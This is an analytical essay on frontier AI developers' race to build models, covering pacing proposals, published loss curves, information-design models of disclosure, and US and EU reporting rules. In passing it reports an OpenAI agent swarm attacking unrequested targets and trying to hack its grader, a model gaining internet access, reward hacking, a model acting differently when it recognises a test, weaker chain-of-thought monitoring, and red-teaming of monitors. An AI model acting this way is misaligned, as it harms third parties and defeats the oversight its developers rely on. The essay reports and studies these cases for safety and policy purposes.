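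In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and Amodei argued that every leading developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

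Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. This is one of the better-documented cases of news about a rival leading to more safety work, since the commitment was new and Amodei named the incident as a reason. But the news was more about an accident than about OpenAI's position in the race. It resembles the helpful kind of public news in Angeletos and Pavan's investment example.

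Anthropic's position may have made the call easier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader that feels secure can be more cautious, as in the 2013 race model, but a leader could also favour a general slowdown to protect its lead. The call is consistent with both motives. Under Fudenberg and Koh's plan for pacing, a leader has to do more, because it must slow down while its rival catches up.

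Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI as part of SpaceX, both welcomed the proposal. Their reaction is weak evidence that Amodei changed anyone's mind, because Pachocki had written on 6 September, about a week before Amodei's essay appeared, that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Developers have found it harder to agree on the details. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (2026) describes Altman taking employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will have difficulty getting all the leading developers to agree on one.

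OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that this came "at a real competitive cost". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. By that account, OpenAI was reacting to its own system rather than to Amodei's call, although the pause began about a week after that call.

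Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists the company's voluntary actions, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next frontier model. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Anthropic moved the effort to alignment research and to protecting its models from theft. The delay changed an existing schedule in favour of safety, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than any of the essays. It also fits Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead, but doesn't show that the promise was the reason.

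### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

On 22 November 2026, between Amodei's two essays, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. To calculate it, researchers give a model text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each successive fragment, or token. For a text of N tokens,

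loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = exp(loss).

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of 2.1. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

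OpenAI measures loss on code from its own software that it kept out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear once this loss fell below 0.8. At about 0.76, models began solving open mathematical problems.

Pachocki proposed that developers all adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike a benchmark, has no maximum score that models can reach and make it uninformative. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs and can introduce new risks.

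Pachocki accepted the competitive disadvantage of publishing for the sake of joint restraint. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he thinks the laboratories want to slow down, but that any company that did so alone would risk handing control of the technology to one that did not. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

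Outside reaction was mostly favourable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanked OpenAI, called on Anthropic and Google to follow, and argued that the trend within each company mattered most at first, even if nobody could compare companies. The post also noted that the measure misses everything after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Accuracy was another concern, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had little unseen code to test on.

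### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December and described this as "responding in kind", a clear case of one developer's disclosure leading to another's. The earlier disclosure may not have been the only cause, since outsiders had also been asking Anthropic to publish.

Along with the losses, Kaplan gave scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and measures models once all their training is done. The table shows some of these figures, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

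| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not given |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
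| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but raised three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower capability score.

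Another objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making its product worse. For example, it could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to weaken the finished model or misreport the result, and auditors would have a better chance of catching a false report. Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because companies can game ordinary benchmarks. That is compatible with this objection, which concerns developers trying to look weak because they are under a limit, rather than trying to look strong in a race.

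Kaplan's main safety objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. More intense training worsens the effect of such a mistake. Kaplan also thinks a more capable pretrained model generalises better from alignment training.

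As evidence, Kaplan gave results from automated alignment audits of four models that had gone through later training at the same time. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This supports the objection only weakly, because all four models come from one company and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

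A credible counterargument is that lower loss makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and as loss falls, models can do more without writing anything out. Kaplan acknowledged this problem but replied that the models used as monitors would improve too, and judged uncontrolled reinforcement learning to be the greater risk. Neither company has published a test comparing the two risks.

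Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another side effect that Anthropic raised. Developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. Their published curves would stay flat while their ability to make a large jump grew, so rivals could mistake this preparation for restraint.

Kaplan did not reject pacing. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists the measures that Kaplan would use alongside loss: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside the laboratories to check the figures. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has now also promised to admit such evaluators, but The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays mentions outside checks.

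### What the curves tell a rival

Each curve shows how fast a developer is improving and roughly how far its unreleased models are ahead of its products. OpenAI's November model has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. Anthropic's best loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November, and at that rate its strongest internal model is a little over three months ahead of Fable 5.2. These estimates are rough, but leaderboards omit this kind of information, and it is directly relevant to the observation lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

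Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 do not show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's figures were per token and Anthropic's per character. If OpenAI's tokens averaged 3.2 characters, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would be 0.238 per character, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. If they averaged 4 characters, it would be 0.19, and OpenAI would appear far ahead.

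Comparing percentage changes does not solve the problem. OpenAI's loss fell by 26 percent from GPT-3.5 to its November model, and Anthropic's fell by 28 percent from Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313, to its November model. But the starting models differed in ability, and some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If that share is larger in one company's code, the same improvement in prediction produces a smaller percentage fall. For a valid comparison, both companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and report the results in the same units.

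Kaplan's capability scores reveal much more about the gap, because they put both companies on one scale. Fable 5.2 is 3 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's November model is almost 10 points above it. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. Anthropic does not have a score for OpenAI's unreleased model, but OpenAI can test that model on similar benchmarks and estimate how it compares with Anthropic's best. OpenAI may therefore have learned more about its position from the reply to the loss curve than Anthropic learned from the curve.

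Loss is also more useful for alarming a rival than for reassuring one. Kaplan observes that it tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss therefore shows that a developer is at least fairly capable, but a developer with a high loss may still be strong, since reinforcement learning may have added a great deal. Transparency helps anxious developers if they learn that a rival is well behind, and it helps with pacing if they can see that a rival has held back. Loss alone can't establish either, particularly if a developer can easily make its figure look worse.

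Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, well below what outsiders had assumed. A smaller developer that had thought the frontier was beyond its budget might now try to reach it. This information is more about what is possible than about Anthropic's position, and it could draw more competitors into the race even if the leaders slowed down.

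Anthropic is more guarded about information that could help rivals work faster. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. But when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind them.

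It is too early to tell whether the curves changed either company's pace. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eight days after OpenAI published its curve, but four days before publishing its own figures, and Amodei had called for pacing more than two months earlier. A convincing test would compare each company's training, testing and release plans from before 22 November with what it did afterwards.

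## Choosing what to reveal, how precisely and when

As Faisal notes, readers can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not their heights, so they can tell how fast each company is improving without learning which is ahead. This partial disclosure is an accident of how the companies measure loss. Information design is the study of how to deliberately choose which facts to reveal, to whom and how precisely, in order to influence what people do.

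The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, but must report the findings honestly. The judge convicts nobody without an investigation and 30 percent of defendants with a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), or 50 percent, so the judge convicts everyone incriminated, which is 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

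By contrast, a regulator trying to prevent accidents wants developers to conclude as rarely as possible that the race is close enough to justify cutting back on safety.

### The shape of the risk curve

Accident risk can be plotted as a curve against the strength of the developers' belief that the race is close. An announcement can raise or lower that belief, but if the developers are rational, the possible new beliefs must average out to the old one. The effect of disclosure on average risk therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

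Disclosure raises average risk where the curve of risk against the belief that the race is close is convex (bends upwards), because a rise in the belief then adds more risk than an equal fall removes. It lowers average risk where the curve is concave (bends downwards). Suppose the belief p is 50 percent, and the risk is 20 percent when the race is certainly close and zero when it certainly is not. Average risk under full disclosure is then 10 percent. Under silence, it is 5 percent if the curve is 0.2p², which is convex, and about 14 percent if the curve is 0.2√p, which is concave.

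Many risk curves are convex in some places and concave in others. The lowest average risk that any disclosure policy can achieve then lies on the lower convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never goes above the original. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the upper concave envelope instead, because their prosecutor wants to maximize the chance of conviction.

### Partial disclosure in a race

Suppose two developers both rush, skipping the safety test, if they think a close race is at least 50 percent likely, and both run the test otherwise. This cutoff is between one third and two thirds, the range where each developer in the earlier example does best to match its rival.

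If the developers initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the race is close, they stay careful when told nothing. Under full disclosure, they rush whenever the race is close, which is 30 percent of the time. A badly designed report could do even more harm. If it labeled all the close races and three in seven of the others as close, the developers would rush 60 percent of the time, just as the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants.

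If they start at 60 percent, silence makes them rush every time, and full disclosure reduces this to 60 percent. A regulator can do better by announcing only some of the close races. Let q be the chance of an announcement, which raises the belief to 100 percent, and let b be the belief when there is none. Since beliefs must average out to 60 percent,

q × 1 + (1 − q) × b = 0.6.

If b were exactly 50 percent, q would be 20 percent. Because b has to stay just below 50 percent, q must be slightly higher. For example, if the regulator announced 35 percent of close races, the probability of an announcement would be 0.6 × 0.35, or 21 percent. Without an announcement, the chance of a close race would be 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.40), or about 49 percent, and the developers would run the test.

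| Policy | Chance of rushing from a 30% belief | Chance of rushing from a 60% belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Reveal everything | 30% | 60% |
| Best partial disclosure | 0% | Just over 20% |
| Most provocative disclosure | 60% | 100% |

If an untested model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, as assumed earlier, the best policy at a belief of 60 percent reduces accident risk from 20 percent to just over 4 percent. The regulator could announce the 35 percent of close races with the smallest gaps instead of picking races at random.

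More generally, if developers start with a belief p and rush at a cutoff t below p, the lowest achievable chance of rushing is just over

(p − t) / (1 − t).

For the anxious developers who saw an 80 percent chance of being level, this gives 60 percent, or an accident risk of just over 12 percent, compared with 16 percent under full disclosure.

The cutoff is uncertain because each developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) extends the method to several players who respond to one another. Designers usually assume that players will settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers, but the paper also describes a cautious version in which the designer plans for the worst one. In the race, skipping together becomes an equilibrium once the belief reaches one third. A cautious regulator facing a belief of 60 percent must therefore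 bring that belief below one third whenever it makes no announcement, and accept a 40 percent chance of rushing.

The regulator may also misjudge what developers believe. Suppose it can't tell whether they initially put the chance of a close race at 30 or 60 percent, considers both equally likely, and knows that their estimate is accurate in either case. Developers then rush 50 percent of the time on average if the regulator stays silent, and 45 percent if it discloses everything. If it announces only 35 percent of close races, they rush about 16 percent of the time. Partial disclosure is a good hedge because, compared with silence, it makes developers who start at 30 percent rush only a little more often and those who start at 60 percent rush much less often.

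### Thresholds, bands, delays and safety effort

The simplest partial report reveals only whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would suit the shared limits that Pachocki proposed, but it would not show how far a developer is from the threshold on either side. Monitors would therefore have no warning that a developer was approaching a limit, and a report made on crossing it would come too late for them to check the safeguards that should already be in place. A separate, earlier reporting threshold could give that warning. If the limit were a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, a report at 0.73 would give about ten weeks' notice at OpenAI's recent rate of improvement.

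Coarse bands reveal more, but they have to be wide enough to keep developers from rushing. Suppose two developers' scores are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and a race is close if the scores are within 5 points. With no report, neither developer sees more than a 10 percent chance of a close race. If a regulator publishes ten-point bands, two developers in the same band each see at least a 50 percent chance, which is enough to make them rush. They share a band 10 percent of the time, so they rush slightly more often than they would if the regulator published exact scores. With 25-point bands, neither ever sees more than a 40 percent chance, which is too low to make them rush.

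However, wide bands make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a developer has promised to gain 10 points a year but actually gains 20. It crosses a 25-point band in 15 months instead of 30. Its rivals don't know where in the band it started, so the first boundary it crosses doesn't show that it is cheating. They can be sure only when it crosses a second, 15 to 30 months from the start. With ten-point bands, this takes 6 to 12 months. The delay with wider bands could therefore exceed the longest observation lag at which pacing can be sustained.

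Two developers in the same band also cannot tell which of them is ahead. This is a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, which relies on the leader to hold back.

Delayed release hides a developer's current position but eventually reveals its past one. A score published after both developers have decided whether to run a test cannot affect that decision, just as public news in Hirshleifer's analysis does no harm once people have traded. It can still affect the next decision. Two developers that were level will rush if there is a 60 percent chance that they are still level when the report appears, but not if the chance is 45 percent. The right delay therefore depends on how quickly positions change. Any delay also gives a developer that breaks an agreement more time before its rivals find out.

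Anthropic's loss curve illustrates this conflict. 机器之心 notes that the curve included three unreleased models. Anthropic could have hidden its current position by ending the curve at its latest released model, but the unreleased models are the most useful evidence for anyone checking whether the company is holding back.

A developer can also report its safety effort instead of its rank, as Anthropic partly did with its figures on agent oversight and computing power. It expects these figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing. These reports don't have to reveal who is ahead, although a large shift of computing power into training would be a clue. But they are weak evidence of restraint, because a developer can oversee its agents well while building more capable models as fast as it can.

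Reports that some developers neglect safety may also lead others to neglect it, since participants in the race experiment tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce the incentive to respond this way. A penalty for skipping tests would do this, and would make it safer to publish developers' safety records.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who is ahead

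The designs so far leave the risk curve unchanged. An agreement can flatten it, so that developers have less reason to rush even when they know the race is close.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this idea to the 2013 race model. Developers promise that whoever wins will donate a share τ of its profits to good causes. The agreement takes effect only if every developer signs, so none has to fear being bound alone. Donation enmity, written d, measures how much a developer dislikes seeing the money go to those causes, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as its enmity e towards its rivals. The promise changes the enmity that matters for the race to

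e′ = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The paper's main case has two developers, a largest capability μ of 2, and e of 0.5. Without an agreement, the accident risk under public information is 23 percent and each developer expects a payoff of 0.58. If both promise to donate everything, e′ is zero and neither gains by beating the other, so both choose complete safety and each expects a payoff of 1 − d. Before they know their positions, both should therefore sign if d is below about 0.42. If d is 0.2, promising half also helps, lowering the risk to 13 percent and raising each developer's expected payoff to 0.67.

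The paper concludes that developers would have no reason to leave the agreement once they learned their positions, which seems too strong. Its own analysis shows that a leader that would choose complete safety anyway gains nothing from the agreement and gives up part of its prize. In the main case, the leader's advantage is large enough for this 56 percent of the time. If d is 0.2 and the promise covers all profits, the leader would prefer no agreement 64 percent of the time.

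But these departures would do little damage in the model, because they happen only when the lead is large. If leaders could cancel the agreement whenever they preferred to, the accident risk would be 0.8 percent, compared with 23 percent if nobody had signed. A greater danger is that the winner refuses to pay. The paper notes that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expected this, the promise would not make them any safer.

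If positions are still private, waiting to negotiate the agreement could also reveal them to rivals, because a developer that refuses to sign may show that it thinks it is well ahead. Signing early avoids this because no developer yet has a lead to protect.

### Disclosing only to a rival that does the same

Developers that have no agreement could make disclosure conditional. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of two countries close to war over territory. One country would concede more if it knew that the other's army was strong. The strong country could let in inspectors to show this, but they would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. It therefore keeps them out, and the countries may fight a war that both would rather avoid.

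Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Each side uses a device, such as a computer program, that reveals its information only if the other side's device will reveal its own and carry out an agreed action. Here the action would include accepting a fair division of the territory and leaving the weak point alone. If one side's device does not meet these conditions, the other side reveals nothing and punishes that side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any outcome the players could reach together, provided that each player expects to get at least as much from it as it could secure while being punished.

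In the race, each developer's device would reveal that developer's score and commit the developer to running the safety test, but only if the rival's device did the same. Two evenly matched developers would then each get 0.75 instead of 0.60, even though both would know the race was close. OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss curve before any rival had promised anything in return.

Conditional devices can get stuck if each waits for the other to go first. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that have a small chance ε of cooperating unconditionally. A cheating player can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest possible payoff. When ε is 1 percent, the most it can gain is about 2 percent of that payoff.

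The practical difficulties are much larger. A company has no program governing its behaviour that it could show a rival. *Commitment Games* suggests that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where they would inspect each other's code and release only the information both sides had agreed to share. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explores a similar idea for people, using the example of generals who inspect each other's weapons and then forget what they saw if negotiations fail. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system has the abilities their theory requires, so the theory is more useful as a standard to aim for than as a design for today's developers.

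### Whether a disclosure rule would hold

Partial disclosure usually works only if the regulator can't abandon its rule. When developers believe there is a 60 percent chance that the race is close, the rule requires the regulator to announce some close races. Each announcement makes the developers rush, so the regulator would be tempted to stay silent. But if developers expected it to always stay silent, silence would leave their belief at 60 percent and they would always rush.

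Silence can also be hard to maintain at a belief of 30 percent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an attacker that does not know whether a defender is strong or weak. An AI helping the defender has an incentive to prove the defender's strength whenever it can, because proof prevents an attack. The attacker can then infer weakness from silence, which may leave the defender worse off on average than if the AI had known nothing. Similarly, if every developer with a large lead proved it to impress customers, rivals would take silence as a sign of a close race. They would then rush 30 percent of the time, as they do under full disclosure.

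Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of institutions that commit in advance. Schools adopt coarse grading policies, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. An AI regulator could likewise fix the tests, the bands and the publication dates before any developer takes the tests.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies when someone who can make only provable statements does as well as someone bound by a rule. Suppose the regulator can prove that a race is not among the 35 percent of close races with the smallest gaps. It will do so whenever this is true, because the developers then run the test. When it is false, the regulator can't make the statement, and the developers correctly infer that the race is among that 35 percent. Thresholds that outsiders can check therefore have an advantage, since they can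 produce the same result as the binding rule without requiring one.

Even a fixed test may not be enough if the tester can run others in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that commits to one test but can privately run more and publish only the results it likes. If selective publication would benefit the sender, and the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender could run, the sender cannot do as well as it would with full commitment. AI developers test their own models constantly, so a rule that covers only the official test would leave rivals uncertain about the other tests.

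Leaks are a more serious problem. Bergemann and Morris show that a designer has less influence over players who already have their own information. Rivals can test any released model themselves, and Ding cites the Navier–Stokes episode as evidence that developers respond to rumours. The theoretically best policy is especially vulnerable to leaks, because it leaves developers only just below the point at which they would rush. In the example, developers put the chance of a close race at 49 percent when the regulator makes no announcement. A rumour that is twice as likely to circulate in a close race as otherwise would raise this to 66 percent.

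The cautious policy that keeps the belief below one third could just withstand that rumour, but it roughly doubles the chance of rushing, from about 20 to 40 percent. Partial disclosure therefore suits information that rivals can't easily discover, such as the results of unreleased models. A coarse report on a released model may hide little from rivals while making it harder for the public to check what developers are doing.

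Vague reports can also arouse suspicion. If developers can choose between publishing an exact score and a band, rivals will wonder what those that choose the band are hiding. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the same format from everyone, and it can require evaluators to disclose what they have left out. When Anthropic redacted parts of its assessment, METR kept the right to say so, and to say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers did not have to guess whether anything was hidden.

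## Who should receive capability reports

METR read evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and therefore from its rivals. If a few trusted readers get a detailed report and everyone else gets a brief one, the trusted readers can check a developer's progress without showing its rivals how close the race is. This works only if the trusted readers can act on the report and keep it from rivals.

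### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | What it can do with a report | How rivals may learn the contents |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Check claims, choose other products, press for new laws | They can read it too |
| Rival developers | Look for the same hazard in their own models, match a rival's restraint, or speed up | They receive it directly |
| Governments | Impose safeguards, warn other agencies and allies | Leaks, or visible action against a model |
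| Independent evaluators | Test the developer's claims and safeguards | Published findings, or staff who move to a rival |
| Defenders, such as software makers | Repair weaknesses before attackers can use them | Repairs that hint at what prompted them |

There is good evidence that confidential readers can improve safety. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found flaws in safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared with them privately. Publishing the same details would have helped attackers. But the companies had agreed to these tests, so the results don't show what an evaluator could find at an unwilling developer.

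Some recipients of capability reports also compete with the developers who send them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies renting out computing power could refuse to run a model that has a dangerous capability. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing power and also develop AI.

A leak to one rival can do as much harm as publication. In the earlier example, where the developers have a one-in-five chance of being level, the accident risk rises from zero to 4 percent whether one developer learns the gap or both do. If ten offices hold the report and each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 40 percent and the accident risk is 1.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if only one office holds it.

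### What current rules reveal, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares California's and New York's laws with a European code, a federal order and an industry agreement.

| Rule | What the public sees | Who receives more | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | State Office of Emergency Services | In force |
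| New York's RAISE Act | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | European AI Office | Voluntary, but supports a binding law |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Little, because officials have withheld details | Federal government, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary framework |
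| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nothing required | Member companies | Voluntary, announced in 2025 |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

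Reports on internal use are kept more private. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only staff who need the information may see the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The law therefore gives rivals information about a model only around its release, when they could test it themselves.

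The size threshold may leave out important models. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, SB 53 requires no release report for those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

California's first AI safety law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases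 catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit the deception. An attack that hurt nobody and did little damage does not clearly fit any of these categories.

New York's law has almost the same publication rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office may also share the confidential summaries about internal use with other government bodies, while SB 53 expressly allows this only for incident and whistleblower reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, dates the final version to 27 March 2026.

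New York is still building the capacity to read these reports. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November, the office had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

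Both states' channels could also disappear. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

The EU code provides more information to the regulator and less to the public. Developers that sign it send the European AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. The code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act gives the European Commission power to enforce the relevant rules from August 2026.

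The federal order of June 2026 is formally voluntary. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Rivals can infer from this kind of intervention that officials consider a model unusually powerful, even if nobody publishes a test result. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

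In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which members would share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern directly with rival members. This can help every member fix a shared weakness quickly, but it also risks the pursuit described in Ding's model.

### Telling defenders first

O'Brien and colleagues developed their proposal for coordinated disclosure partly through interviews with 66 experts. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where researchers often report a flaw privately so that its owner can fix it before attackers hear of it. The process has four steps:

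1. A finder, such as a developer, an outside evaluator or a government tester, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it to the developer and a central coordinator.
2. The coordinator, preferably a US government office, judges how serious the report is and passes important ones to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
3. The agency checks the finding and brings together defenders, who may include other agencies, AI companies and the owners of threatened systems.
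4. The defenders prepare for as long as possible before the public learns of the capability.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find and repair weak points. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

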